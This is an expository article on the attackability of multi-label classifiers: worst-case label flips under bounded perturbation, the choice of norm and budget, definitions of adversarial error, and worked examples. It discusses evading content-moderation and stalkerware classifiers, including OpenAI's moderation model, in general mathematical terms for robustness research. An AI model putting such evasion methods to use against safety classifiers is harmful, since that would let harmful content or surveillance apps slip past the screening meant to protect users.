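# Attackability of multi-label classifiers: defining, estimating and certifying the worst-case risk under bounded perturbation

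## Multi-label classifiers, evasion attacks and the question of attackability

A multi-label classifier assigns several yes-or-no labels to a single input, such as an image, a message or a mobile app. Its attackability is the most damage that a change of limited size to the input can do to those labels, averaged over the inputs the classifier was built to handle. Attackability is a topic in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Most early work in that field dealt with classifiers that give a single answer. Yang, Han and Zhang (2021) formally defined attackability for multi-label classifiers in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*.

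### From scores to labels

The more familiar kind of classifier assigns each input exactly one class. A program that reads handwritten digits, for example, must choose one of ten. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2019) contrast this with cases where the classes overlap. A document can be about politics, economics and diplomacy, and a photograph of scenery can contain both fields and mountains. The number of labels that apply varies from input to input.

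The classifier takes an input $x$, a list of numbers such as pixel values or word frequencies, and computes a score for each of the $m$ labels. It assigns label $j$ if the score $h_j(x)$ is positive and does not if it is negative, so with scores of 1.2, −0.4 and 0.1 it assigns the first and third labels. Many systems produce scores between 0 and 1 and compare each with a threshold, often 0.5. Subtracting the threshold from each score gives the same sign rule. The true labels form a vector $y$, with $y_j = +1$ if label $j$ applies and $y_j = -1$ if it does not, so $y_j h_j(x)$ is positive exactly when the classifier is right about label $j$.

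OpenAI's moderation model, which developers use to screen text and images for harmful content, is a multi-label classifier. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), it covers 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence, as well as narrower ones such as threatening harassment and graphic violence. It returns a score from 0 to 1 and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. In an example from OpenAI's guide for developers, a single frame of a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. Seven of the categories work on text only, and an image sent alone scores 0 in all seven, so $m$ is in effect 6 for such an image. The guide also advises developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policies. Two applications may therefore apply different thresholds to the same scores, which makes them different classifiers,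 and one may be easier to attack than the other.

OpenAI publishes this model's accuracy in each category on text from public data, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. The area is 1 when the scores rank every harmful item above every harmless one, and it ranges from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. These figures are averages over ordinary test items. They don't measure how the model performs on messages reworked to get past the flags, and OpenAI's document has no figure for that case.

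### Evasion attacks

An evasion attack changes the input of a trained classifier in order to alter its output. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The US standards agency NIST (2025) places evasion attacks in the deployment stage, after training is over. Tampering with the training data is instead called a poisoning attack. NIST traces early instances of evasion to 1988, and to work on spam filters in 2004. The modern literature starts in 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks and simpler models.

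Write $r$ for the perturbation, the list of numbers that the attacker adds to the input, so that the classifier receives $x + r$. To say that a perturbation is small one needs a norm, a rule that gives the whole list a single size. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line length, and the $L_\infty$ norm is the largest single entry with its sign dropped. The perturbation $r = (3, -4)$ has $L_2$ size $\sqrt{9+16} = 5$ and $L_\infty$ size 4. On an image, an $L_\infty$ limit caps the change at each pixel and lets the attacker touch every one of them, while an $L_2$ limit caps the total, which the attacker can spend on a few pixels or spread thinly over many. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size that $r$ may have. (Yang and colleagues write it $\mu_r$ in their first paper.)

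The two groups used the gradient in 2013. The gradient of a score is the list of its rates of change, one for each number in the input. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. An attacker steps against the gradient of a label's score to remove that label from an input, and along the gradient to add it. Computing gradients directly requires full access to the model, a setting that NIST calls white-box, and attackers of a commercial service usually have much less. The white-box setting is still the natural one for attackability, because attackability depends on which damaging perturbations exist, whether or not an outsider could find them.

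In statistics, a loss is a number that measures how bad a classifier's output is for one input. The simplest loss here is the number of wrong labels. The risk is the expected loss, which is the average loss over inputs drawn at random from a given distribution.

### Why several labels change the problem

An attacker who will accept any wrong answer from a single-output classifier either succeeds or fails. With $m$ labels, an attack can succeed to different degrees, and the attacker has to choose which labels to flip as well as how to flip them. Thirteen labels allow $2^{13} - 1 = 8{,}191$ different sets of flips, and sixteen allow 65,535. The attacker can't choose each flip independently, because every score depends on the same input and one perturbation changes all of them. This is true even when developers train a separate binary classifier for each label, which *Towards Stalkerware Detection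 with Precise Warnings* (Han, Roundy and Tamersoy, 2021) describes as a common approach.

The number of labels an attacker can flip may depend on which norm bounds the perturbation. In a small example, $x = (1, 1)$ and two labels both apply, with scores $h_1(x) = x_1$ and $h_2(x) = x_2$. Both scores equal 1, so both labels are predicted correctly. With an $L_2$ budget of 1.2, the attacker can make either score negative by subtracting 1.1 from one coordinate. Making both negative takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which exceeds the budget. With an $L_\infty$ budget of 1.2, the attacker can use $r = (-1.1, -1.1)$, which makes both scores negative.

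If the second score is instead $h_2(x) = x_1$, one step of 1.1 flips both labels under either norm. If it is $h_2(x) = 3 - x_1$, both labels are still correct at the start, but the first flips only if $x_1$ drops below 0 and the second only if $x_1$ rises above 3. No perturbation budget is large enough to flip both at once.

Yang, Han and Zhang (2021), in *Attack Transferability Characterization for Adversarially Robust Multi-label Classification*, illustrate a similar contrast with a picture of decision boundaries, the lines on which a score is zero. In their example, a perturbation flips one label when the boundaries of two labels cross at right angles, but a perturbation of the same size flips both when the boundaries line up. They expect boundaries to line up when labels often occur together in the data. Such pairs are fairly common. In the apps that Han and colleagues labelled by hand,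 for instance, e-mail access and keystroke logging were strongly associated.

Attackers of multi-label classifiers have different goals. Song and colleagues let the attacker choose one set of labels to flip and another to leave unchanged. Yang and colleagues study an attacker who has no particular target labels and flips as many as the perturbation budget allows. How useful a flip is to the attacker also depends on how the application uses the classifier's predictions. If an application deletes every post flagged in at least one category, a post flagged in three categories stays up only if a single perturbation clears all three flags.

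### Two motivating cases

Yang and colleagues open their first paper with two examples. The first is a surveillance app of the kind that Roundy, Barmaimon Mendelberg and colleagues, in *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks*, call creepware. Such an app often deserves several malicious labels because it uses several functions of the phone. Its makers alter the program slightly so that a classifier misses the most serious labels, such as remote recording of calls or access to private files, but still detects a milder one, GPS tracking. The app then passes for a parental monitor. The second example is an image in a recommendation system. A spammer embeds an advertisement or toxic content in a picture and adjusts it until the screening system misses that content but still recognises the harmless part of the scene. Song and colleagues had already used nearly the same example,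 in which the spammer needs the system to keep labelling the picture as scenery so that it reaches users who like scenery.

Multi-label classifiers exist for this kind of app. Han and colleagues built one that reads an app's title and store description and assigns up to 14 surveillance capabilities, from call logs to the microphone. Of the 1,462 stalkerware apps they had labelled by hand, 27% had more than one capability. Yang and colleagues ran some of their experiments on 966 creepware apps, with 16 possible labels and an average of about two per app.

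*Catch Me If You Scan*, by Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings, followed four stalkerware families across versions from 2012 to 2025 and found that one had recently rebranded itself as a parental monitoring tool. This is the kind of camouflage Yang and colleagues describe, though changing a product's name and marketing is very different from making a numerical perturbation of minimal size. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. The motivating cases show that people try to evade such classifiers, but they are weaker evidence that anyone does it by solving the mathematical problem that attackability poses.

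Attackability also doesn't match the attacker's goal. The app maker and the spammer both want to flip particular labels and leave others unchanged, but attackability counts every flip equally. If an attacker can remove five trivial labels from one classifier's output but only "records calls" from another's, the first classifier is rated more attackable, even though the app maker would much rather face the second.

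### The term and the question

In the early 2000s, Howard, Pincus and Wing used "attackability" in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces* for the likelihood that someone will successfully attack a software system. They gauged it by counting the features that offer an opening, and meant it as a relative measure for comparing versions of a system. In August 2020, Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) applied the word to classifiers with discrete inputs in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*. Their group included two of the multi-label paper's three authors. Zhuo Yang, in *To Encourage or to Restrict*, a talk on label dependency in multi-label learning, describes the multi-label definition as the first of its kind.

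Later work has not settled on one meaning of "attackability". *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) applies the word to a single input and measures it by the smallest perturbation that changes the model's classification. Yang and colleagues' multi-label definition instead fixes the size of the perturbation and measures the damage.

Yang and colleagues take as given a limit on the perturbation and a distribution $P$ of "legal" inputs, meaning the unperturbed inputs that a classifier $h$ is supposed to handle. They then ask, "what is the worst-case miss-classification risk of h under the attack?" A higher risk means a more attackable classifier. A classifier is certified to be not attackable if no perturbation within the limit can change its output.

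That passage contains three different problems. One is to find the largest number of labels that can be wrong for a fixed input $x$ when the perturbation $r$ can take any value within the budget. The answer is a whole number from 0 to $m$ and applies only to that input.

Another question concerns the distribution, and its answer is an average of these worst cases, which can hide how much they vary between inputs. A classifier that can lose ten labels on one input in ten, and none on the rest, has the same risk as one that can lose exactly one label on every input.

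The certificate proves that a classifier's output is stable under bounded perturbation, not that it is correct. For example, a moderation classifier that never flags anything is non-attackable because no perturbation can alter its output, but it is wrong about every harmful post it receives. Its risk, which counts wrong labels, is well above zero.

A certificate also requires a different kind of evidence. Finding a perturbation that flips four labels proves that at least four can flip, but failing to find one that flips five does not prove that five cannot, since a better search might succeed. NIST notes that the field has a history of defences that looked sound against weak attacks but broke under stronger ones.

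These dependencies determine the order of the work. An assessor first has to define an attack by choosing the norm, the budget and the change in output that matters, because every later number is relative to those choices. The next step is to estimate the worst case for one input, and then the average of these worst cases over legal inputs. Both are hard to compute exactly, but actual attacks give a lower bound and certification gives an upper bound. If the bounds are close, the attackability is known for practical purposes; otherwise, the assessor has to work out whether the attack was too weak or the proof too loose. The question of why one classifier is more attackable than another makes sense only once these bounds are available.

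## Choosing what counts as an attack: the budget and the change in output

The same classifier can look fragile under one choice of norm, budget and change in output and robust under another, yet papers often specify these choices in only a line or two.

### The norm, the budget and the scale

Yang and colleagues limit the $L_2$ size of the perturbation and remark that this costs no generality. That may be true of their theory, but it isn't true of the numbers. For a perturbation $r$ made of $d$ numbers,

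$$\|r\|_\infty \le \|r\|_2 \le \sqrt{d}\,\|r\|_\infty .$$

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has $d = 268{,}203$, so $\sqrt{d}$ is about 518. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the $L_\infty$ budget is 8/255, a common choice. This budget allows perturbations with an $L_2$ size of up to $\sqrt{d} \times 8/255 \approx 16.2$, but rules out changing a single colour value by 0.1, even though that change has an $L_2$ size of only 0.1. We can therefore infer very little about one norm from a result for the other.

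The right norm depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who edits an image file and wants to go unnoticed can change every pixel a little, while someone who sticks a printed pattern on an object in front of a camera can change a few pixels by any amount. Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) study the second kind of attack in *PatchDEMUX*. Their attacker can set any pixel values inside a region of limited size, placed anywhere in the image, but can't change anything outside it. They describe this as a special case of a limit on the $L_0$ norm, which counts how many entries change, regardless of how much each one changes.

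A budget also needs a stated scale, because perturbation sizes measured in different ways can't be compared without conversion. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *When Measures are Unreliable*, rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1 before they attack. In one of their experiments on COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, the average perturbation has an $L_2$ size of 1.23. The same perturbation measures 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 157 on the original scale from 0 to 255. Hu, Ke and colleagues (2021), in *T$_k$ML-AP*, divide the $L_2$ size by the number of pixels and get values around 0.005 for their attack.

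In the human trials in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), participants spotted perturbations of 4/255 or more in most cases, and over 80% of the time at 8/255. These results cast doubt on the usual assumption that people won't notice a change of 8/255. Whether this matters depends on whether a person will see the perturbed input. A spammer who only has to get past an automatic filter can use a visible perturbation, as long as the advertisement stays readable.

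There is no single correct budget. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the worst case can only stay the same or get worse as the budget grows. Yang and colleagues raise the budget in steps and report the number of flipped labels at each step, which is more informative than a figure for one budget.

The assessor must also measure the perturbation from the original input, which even experienced researchers have failed to do. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) attacked a defence for image classifiers. In the first version of the report, the attack ran in several rounds, and the code measured each round's perturbation from the output of the previous round. Fort (2025), who co-designed the defence, found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution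 Self-Ensembles* that the total grew by about 8/255 per round and could reach 160/255 after twenty. The first version put the defence's accuracy under attack near zero, but that figure was for a much larger budget. After fixing the bug, Zhang and colleagues measured 14% on CIFAR-100 and 11% on CIFAR-10, two standard sets of small images. The defence was still weak, as these accuracies are far below the 48% and 62% measured under a standard attack.

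### Inputs that could exist

A limit on the size of $r$ does not ensure that $x + r$ is a possible input. This is easy to fix for images, by keeping every pixel value in its range and rounding it to a value that a file can store, but harder for other data. Yang and colleagues motivate their work with app makers who alter a program, but the classifier they attack reads TF-IDF vectors, which are lists of word weights computed from an app's store description and from signatures of the phone services it uses. An attacker can't set those weights directly. They would have to rewrite the description or the program to produce the intended vector, and the app would still have to run.

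In Genbase, another of their datasets, each input is a string of zeros and ones that records which structural signatures a protein has. Changing a 0 to 0.3 produces an input that no protein could have. If a perturbation can only flip entries between 0 and 1, flipping $k$ entries has an $L_2$ size of $\sqrt{k}$, so every $L_2$ budget from 1 to just under $\sqrt{2}$ allows at most one flip. An $L_\infty$ budget below 1 allows no flips, while a budget of 1 allows every entry to be flipped at once.

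The formal definition in Yang and colleagues' paper restricts only the size of $r$, not whether the perturbed input is valid. The worst case it allows is therefore at least as bad as anything a real attacker could achieve. This is harmless for a certificate, because a proof that covers every perturbation within the budget also covers the valid ones. It is a problem for attacks, because a damaging vector may not correspond to any app that someone could build.

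### Three definitions of adversarial error

On the output side, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, noticed that researchers were using the term "adversarial example" for different things. Write $\hat{y}(x)$ for the classifier's answer, $c(x)$ for the true answer and $x' = x + r$ for the perturbed input. The definitions differ in what they compare $\hat{y}(x')$ with:

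- **Prediction change:** $\hat{y}(x') \ne \hat{y}(x)$. The answer differs from the classifier's own earlier answer.
- **Corrupted instance:** $\hat{y}(x') \ne c(x)$. The answer differs from the true answer for the original input.
- **Error region:** $\hat{y}(x') \ne c(x')$. The answer differs from the true answer for the perturbed input.

All three definitions agree if the classifier is right about $x$ and the perturbation does not change the true answer. Diochnos and colleagues call the requirement that nearby inputs share a true answer "truth proximity". They use simple rules on bit strings to show that the definitions can give very different results when this requirement fails.

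Suppose the true answer is yes whenever two particular bits are both 1, but the classifier requires those two and eighteen others to be 1. In a random string, about ten of the twenty bits are 0, so changing the classifier's answer takes about ten flips on average. Causing a mistake takes only about one, because the attacker just has to set the two relevant bits to 1, which makes the true answer yes while the classifier still answers no. The classifier therefore looks robust under the prediction-change definition but fragile under the error-region definition. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it guarantees that the classifier is wrong about the perturbed input.

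It is hard to measure because perturbed inputs usually have no true labels, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) point out in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. They use the corrupted-instance definition instead, which works as a substitute only to the extent that truth proximity holds.

Image perturbations within an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 mostly seem to leave the object recognisable, though not always. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), an attack at this budget made a strong CIFAR-10 classifier fail on 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these perturbed images. From their answers, the researchers classed 727 as invalid, meaning that the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the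 classifier. Excluding the invalid images raises the classifier's accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The panel was only three labellers, all from the team, but Fort saw something similar at a lecture, where the audience mostly agreed with a classifier that a perturbed image of a house showed a road. Attackers can also deliberately change what people see in an image. In one test on handwritten digits, reported in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), people still agreed on the original label for only 34 of 100 altered images.

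### From single answers to label vectors

With $m$ labels, each definition turns into a count. Prediction change gives the worst-case change count,

$$F(x) = \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_j(x+r) \ne \hat{y}_j(x)\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The corrupted-instance definition gives the worst-case error count,

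$$C^*(x) = \max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_j(x+r) \ne y_j\big].$$

The error-region count would use the true label of $x + r$ in place of $y_j$. The distinction matters more with several labels, because a perturbation can change whether one label applies without affecting the others. If a patch completely covers a small dog in a photograph of a person, "person" still applies and "dog" arguably doesn't. Dropping "dog" is then an error under the corrupted-instance count but not under the error-region count.

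Yang and colleagues use two of the three definitions. Their risk compares the output on the perturbed input with the original true labels, so it belongs with $C^*(x)$. Their term "not attackable" requires an output that cannot change, so it concerns $F(x)$. In their experiments, they compare attack methods by counting flips only on test inputs where every label starts out correct, so the number of flips equals the number of wrong labels. They compare defences by counting wrong labels over all test inputs. Because the two sets of results cover different inputs, their levels aren't directly comparable.

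### How far apart the two counts can be

Let $e(x)$ be the number of labels that the classifier gets wrong on the unperturbed input. Then

$$|C^*(x) - F(x)| \le e(x).$$

To prove it, fix any perturbation $r$. Let $W(r)$ be the number of wrong labels after the perturbation and $D(r)$ the number of labels that have changed. A label that was right at the start is wrong afterwards exactly when it has changed, so it adds the same amount to $W(r)$ and $D(r)$. Only the $e(x)$ labels that were wrong at the start can make the totals differ, each by one, so $W(r)$ and $D(r)$ differ by at most $e(x)$.

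The $r$ that maximises $W$ gives $C^*(x) = W(r) \le D(r) + e(x) \le F(x) + e(x)$. The $r$ that maximises $D$ gives $F(x) = D(r) \le W(r) + e(x) \le C^*(x) + e(x)$, which completes the proof. Averaged over a set of inputs, the two counts differ by at most the classifier's average number of errors per unperturbed input.

The gap can reach $e(x)$ in either direction. Suppose there are two labels, one of them wrong at the start, and the only change in output possible within the budget flips both. Then $F(x) = 2$, but $C^*(x) = 1$, because the flip corrects one label and makes the other wrong, so one label is wrong both before and after.

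A classifier that never assigns a label, like the moderation classifier that never flags anything, shows the gap in the other direction. Yang and colleagues use VOC2012, a collection of photographs with 20 possible labels, of which an average of 1.39 apply to each image. On these images the empty classifier has $F(x) = 0$ at every budget, but $C^*(x)$ is the number of labels present, so the risk is 1.39. Wang, Webb and Rainforth make the same objection to prediction change in the single-label case, where a network that always gives the same wrong answer never changes its prediction.

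Counting errors instead of changes only partly exposes the empty classifier, because its average of 1.39 wrong labels out of 20 is an error rate of only 7%. A useful classifier that makes 0.5 errors per image normally and 4 under attack has a higher risk than the empty one. An attackability figure should therefore appear alongside the classifier's accuracy without an attack.

This problem may affect Yang and colleagues' results. One of their defences constrains the complexity of the classifier's weights, and they report that stronger versions make classifiers less attackable. On VOC2012, the strongest version cut the macro-F1 score on unperturbed images from 0.736 to 0.143. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false labels; the macro version gives every label equal weight.) The micro-F1 score, which pools all the decisions, fell only from 0.827 to 0.602. One would expect this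 pattern from a classifier that still finds the common labels but rarely predicts the rare ones. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the loss of accuracy, but some of the robustness they gained may be the same kind that an empty classifier has.

### Scoring the damage

Both counts treat all flips alike, but flips can be scored in other ways. This table compares three possible outcomes of an attack on a photograph of a person and a dog, where both labels are correct at the start. The weighted score assigns 5 points to a missed label and 1 to a false one.

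| Outcome of the attack | Wrong labels | Any label wrong | Weighted score | True labels lost from the top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds three false labels, ranked below "person" and "dog" | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Removes both true labels and ranks them below two others | 2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Removes "dog" and ranks it third | 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

The **number of wrong labels** suits systems in which each label feeds a separate decision, such as a search index where every wrong tag spoils one kind of search. The count can mislead because most labels don't apply to most inputs, so false additions can dominate it. On VOC2012, an attacker has about 18.6 labels to add and 1.4 to remove. Jacob and colleagues separate the two kinds of error by reporting precision, the share of assigned labels that are true, and recall, the share of true labels that the classifier assigns. In the table, adding three false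 labels leaves recall at 1 and cuts precision to 0.4, while removing both true labels cuts recall to 0.

Scoring whether **any label is wrong** suits a system that acts on the whole set of labels, where a single mistake ruins the result. With many labels, this score saturates. If a classifier gets each of 20 labels right 97% of the time, independently, then 46% of inputs contain an error before any attack. The score is also the same whether one label is wrong or all twenty are.

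A **weighted count** suits attackers who want to remove particular labels, such as the makers of surveillance apps. The bound on the gap between changes and errors still holds if each label has a fixed weight and $e(x)$ uses the same weights. However, the choice of weights can change which classifier counts as more attackable. In the earlier comparison, one classifier can lose five minor labels and the other can lose only "records calls". If the minor labels weigh 1 each and "records calls" weighs 10, the second classifier is more attackable, by 10 to 5. If "records calls" weighs 4, the first is more attackable, by 5 to 4. An assessor should therefore fix the weights before seeing any results.

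Counting **true labels lost from the top $k$** suits systems that always return the $k$ highest-scoring labels instead of applying a threshold, as many image-annotation and recommendation systems do. It is also the natural score for some certificates. *MultiGuard* (Jia, Qu and Gong, 2022), for example, guarantees that a certain number of true labels stay in the top $k$. The value of $k$ has to match the number of labels the application returns. Hu and colleagues built perturbations to push true labels out of the top 3 on VOC2012 and succeeded on 99.6% of images. The same perturbations succeeded on only 3.6% when the system returned five labels, and on 0.3% when it returned ten. Perturbations built for the top 10 succeeded 98.3% of the time, so longer lists are not safe either.

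Hu and colleagues first define an attack as successful when neither the set of true labels nor the set of top $k$ predicted labels contains the other. Their attack then aims for a stricter condition, that every true label falls outside the top $k$. If an image has three true labels and $k = 3$, displacing one of them counts as a success only under the looser definition. The difference is small on VOC2012, where most images have a single label, and larger on COCO, where images have an average of 3.67. When the attacker must put particular false labels in the top $k$, success also depends on which labels are chosen. For $k = 3$ on VOC2012, Hu and colleagues succeeded 96.6% of the time with the highest-scoring false labels and 75.8% with the lowest-scoring ones. *GSBA$^K$* (2025) uses the same split between easy, random and hard targets, and counts successes at set perturbation sizes.

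A ranking score can also stay high while an important label disappears. Sun and colleagues designed an attack that removes chosen labels from the top $k$ and moves other true labels up to replace them. On COCO with $k = 3$, it removed "person" from the top three for every test image, yet precision among the top three fell by only 0.11. An adapted older attack removed the label almost as often but cut precision by 0.46, which an operator would be far more likely to notice. They tested only images with at least four true labels, so there was always another one to promote. If "person" were an image's only true label, the attack would have no other true label to replace it with.

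## The worst case at a single input

Yang and colleagues define the worst case at one input in the first equation of their 2021 paper. With $\varepsilon$ for the budget, the equation is

$$C^*(x) = \max_{T:\ \|r_T\| \le \varepsilon}\ \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[y_j \ne \mathrm{sgn}(h_j(x+r_T))\big],$$

$$r_T = \arg\min_r \|r\| \ \text{ subject to } \ y_j h_j(x+r) \le 0 \text{ for } j \in T, \quad y_j h_j(x+r) > 0 \text{ for } j \notin T.$$

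Here $T$ is a set of labels, and sgn returns +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score.

The equation is easier to follow from the second line upwards. For each set $T$ of labels, $r_T$ is the shortest perturbation that leaves the labels in $T$ wrong and all the others right. If $r_T$ is longer than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can't produce exactly those errors, which rules out $T$. The worst case is the largest number of wrong labels among the sets that remain.

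Yang and colleagues call $T$ the set of flipped labels, but their conditions define it as the set of labels that are wrong after the perturbation. The two sets differ if the classifier makes mistakes before any attack, because a label that starts out wrong belongs to $T$ unless the perturbation corrects it. With a budget of zero, the only achievable $T$ is the set of initial mistakes, so $C^*(x)$ is $e(x)$ rather than 0.

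### The same number without the sets

Equation 1 is equivalent to the earlier definition of $C^*(x)$ as the largest number of wrong labels over all perturbations of size at most $\varepsilon$, as long as a score of exactly 0 counts as wrong.

To see this, take any perturbation $r$ within the budget and let $T$ be the set of labels it leaves wrong. Since $r$ meets the conditions for $T$, the shortest perturbation that meets them is no longer than $r$, so $T$ passes the budget test. Equation 1 therefore covers every count an attacker can reach within the budget. It can't give a higher count, because each $r_T$ that passes the test is a perturbation within the budget. Yang and colleagues use the two forms interchangeably in their second paper.

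The condition on the labels outside $T$ turns out to be unnecessary. Let $\rho(T)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes at least the labels in $T$ wrong, whatever it does to the others. Then

$$C^*(x) = \max\{\,|T| : \rho(T) \le \varepsilon\,\},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of labels in $T$. This version is easier to work with, because adding a label to $T$ can never make $\rho(T)$ smaller. If a pair of labels is too expensive to flip together, so is every larger set that contains the pair, and a search can skip all of those sets.

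### Three labels, worked exactly

We add a third label, with $h_3(x) = 0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 - 0.4$, to the earlier two-label example, where $x = (1, 1)$, $h_1(x) = x_1$ and $h_2(x) = x_2$. All three labels apply, and each has a score of 1. The weight vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$, each of length 1. A perturbation $r = (r_1, r_2)$ makes label 1 wrong if $r_1 \le -1$, label 2 wrong if $r_2 \le -1$, and label 3 wrong if $0.8r_1 + 0.6r_2 \le -1$.

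For a single label with a linear score, the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary is parallel to the weight vector $w_j$. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives it as $-h_j(x)\,w_j/\|w_j\|^2$, which has length $|h_j(x)|/\|w_j\|$. In this example, that length is 1 for every label.

Flipping labels 1 and 3 together takes a slightly larger perturbation than flipping either one alone. The smallest perturbation that flips label 1, $(-1, 0)$, leaves label 3 with a score of 0.2, and the smallest one that flips label 3, $(-0.8, -0.6)$, leaves label 1 with a score of 0.2. Neither flips both labels, so the smallest joint perturbation reaches the point where the two boundaries cross. Setting $r_1 = -1$ and $0.8r_1 + 0.6r_2 = -1$ gives $r_2 = -1/3$ and a size of $\sqrt{1 + 1/9} \approx 1.054$. The same method for labels 2 and 3 gives $r = (-1/2, -1)$, with a size of $\sqrt{1.25}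 \approx 1.118$.

The smallest perturbation that makes labels 1 and 2 both wrong is still $(-1, -1)$, of size $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$, as in the two-label example. This perturbation gives label 3 a score of $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$, so label 3 is wrong as well. No perturbation makes labels 1 and 2 wrong while keeping label 3 right.

| Labels left wrong | Smallest perturbation | $L_2$ size | Scores afterwards |
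|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−1, 0) | 1 | 0, 1, 0.2 |
| 2 | (0, −1) | 1 | 1, 0, 0.4 |
| 3 | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | (−1, −0.333) | 1.054 | 0, 0.667, 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (−0.5, −1) | 1.118 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 only | none exists | – | – |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (−1, −1) | 1.414 | 0, 0, −0.4 |

As the budget grows, $C^*(x)$ climbs like a staircase:

| $L_2$ budget | $C^*(x)$ |
|---|---|
| below 1 | 0 |
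| from 1 to just under 1.054 | 1 |
| from 1.054 to just under 1.414 | 2 |
| 1.414 or more | 3 |

Causing two errors takes a perturbation only 5% larger than causing one, while causing three takes another 34%. The staircase has no step at 1.118 because the attacker can already flip labels 1 and 3 with a smaller perturbation. With a budget of 1.1, those two labels are the only pair the attacker can flip, so a search that commits to label 2 first ends with one error instead of two.

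The staircase has a different shape under the $L_\infty$ norm. Label 3 flips at a perturbation size of $1/1.4 \approx 0.714$, because the attacker can lower both coordinates at once. Labels 1 and 2 each flip only at size 1, where the perturbation $(-1, -1)$ makes all three labels wrong. The number of wrong labels therefore jumps from 1 to 3.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends a similar curve for classifiers that give a single answer. The curve shows the share of inputs that remain correctly classified as the budget grows, using data from minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Each correctly classified input contributes one step, at the size of that perturbation. With $m$ labels, an input can contribute up to $m$ steps, and the smallest successful perturbation determines only the one at the smallest budget.

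Ties matter in this example because every perturbation in the first table leaves at least one score at exactly 0. The conditions in equation 1 count a label with a score of 0 as wrong, but sgn must return either +1 or −1. If sgn(0) = +1, the sum counts that label as right. With this convention, equation 1 never gives more than one error here, however large the budget, because $(-1, -1)$ is the only perturbation in the table that takes any score below 0.

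This flaw is only in the notation, since an attacker can go slightly past the boundary. Yang and colleagues avoid it in a later formula of the 2021 paper by requiring every score to clear its boundary by a minimum margin $t_j$. Setting $t_j = 0.01$ for all three labels increases the sizes in the first table by 1%.

### How alignment changes the cost

The extra cost of flipping a second label depends on the angle between the two weight vectors. Suppose two labels both apply, both have a score of 1, and both have weight vectors of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. By symmetry, the shortest joint perturbation has the form $r = -c(w_1 + w_2)$. It lowers each score by $c(1 + \cos\theta)$, which has to equal 1, so $c = 1/(1 + \cos\theta)$. The vector $w_1 + w_2$ has length $\sqrt{2 + 2\cos\theta}$, so the size is

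$$\rho(\{1,2\}) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1 + \cos\theta}}.$$

| Direction of the weight vectors | $\cos\theta$ | Size needed to flip both |
|---|---|---|
| Same, so the boundaries coincide | 1 | 1 |
| Labels 1 and 3 above | 0.8 | 1.054 |
| Labels 2 and 3 above | 0.6 | 1.118 |
| Perpendicular | 0 | 1.414 |
| 120° apart | −0.5 | 2 |
| Opposite | −1 | impossible |

The last row matches the earlier case of $h_1(x) = x_1$ and $h_2(x) = 3 - x_1$, in which lowering one score raises the other.

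The effect grows with the number of labels. If $k$ labels have scores of 1 and perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, flipping all of them takes a perturbation of size $\sqrt{k}$. Four errors then require a budget of 2, and 16 errors require a budget of 4. If the 16 boundaries coincide, a budget of 1 is enough for all 16 errors.

The true labels also matter. A perturbation has to lower $y_j h_j$, so the relevant angle is the one between $y_1 w_1$ and $y_2 w_2$. Yang and colleagues use this comparison in their second paper to explain why some trained classifiers are more attackable. For example, suppose a classifier has labels for "indoors" and "outdoors" with exactly opposite weight vectors. On a photograph of a kitchen, "indoors" applies and "outdoors" doesn't, so $y_1 w_1$ and $y_2 w_2$ point the same way, and one push towards "outdoors" causes two errors. If both labels applied to a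 photograph, say of a covered terrace, and the classifier initially got both right, no perturbation could make it get both wrong.

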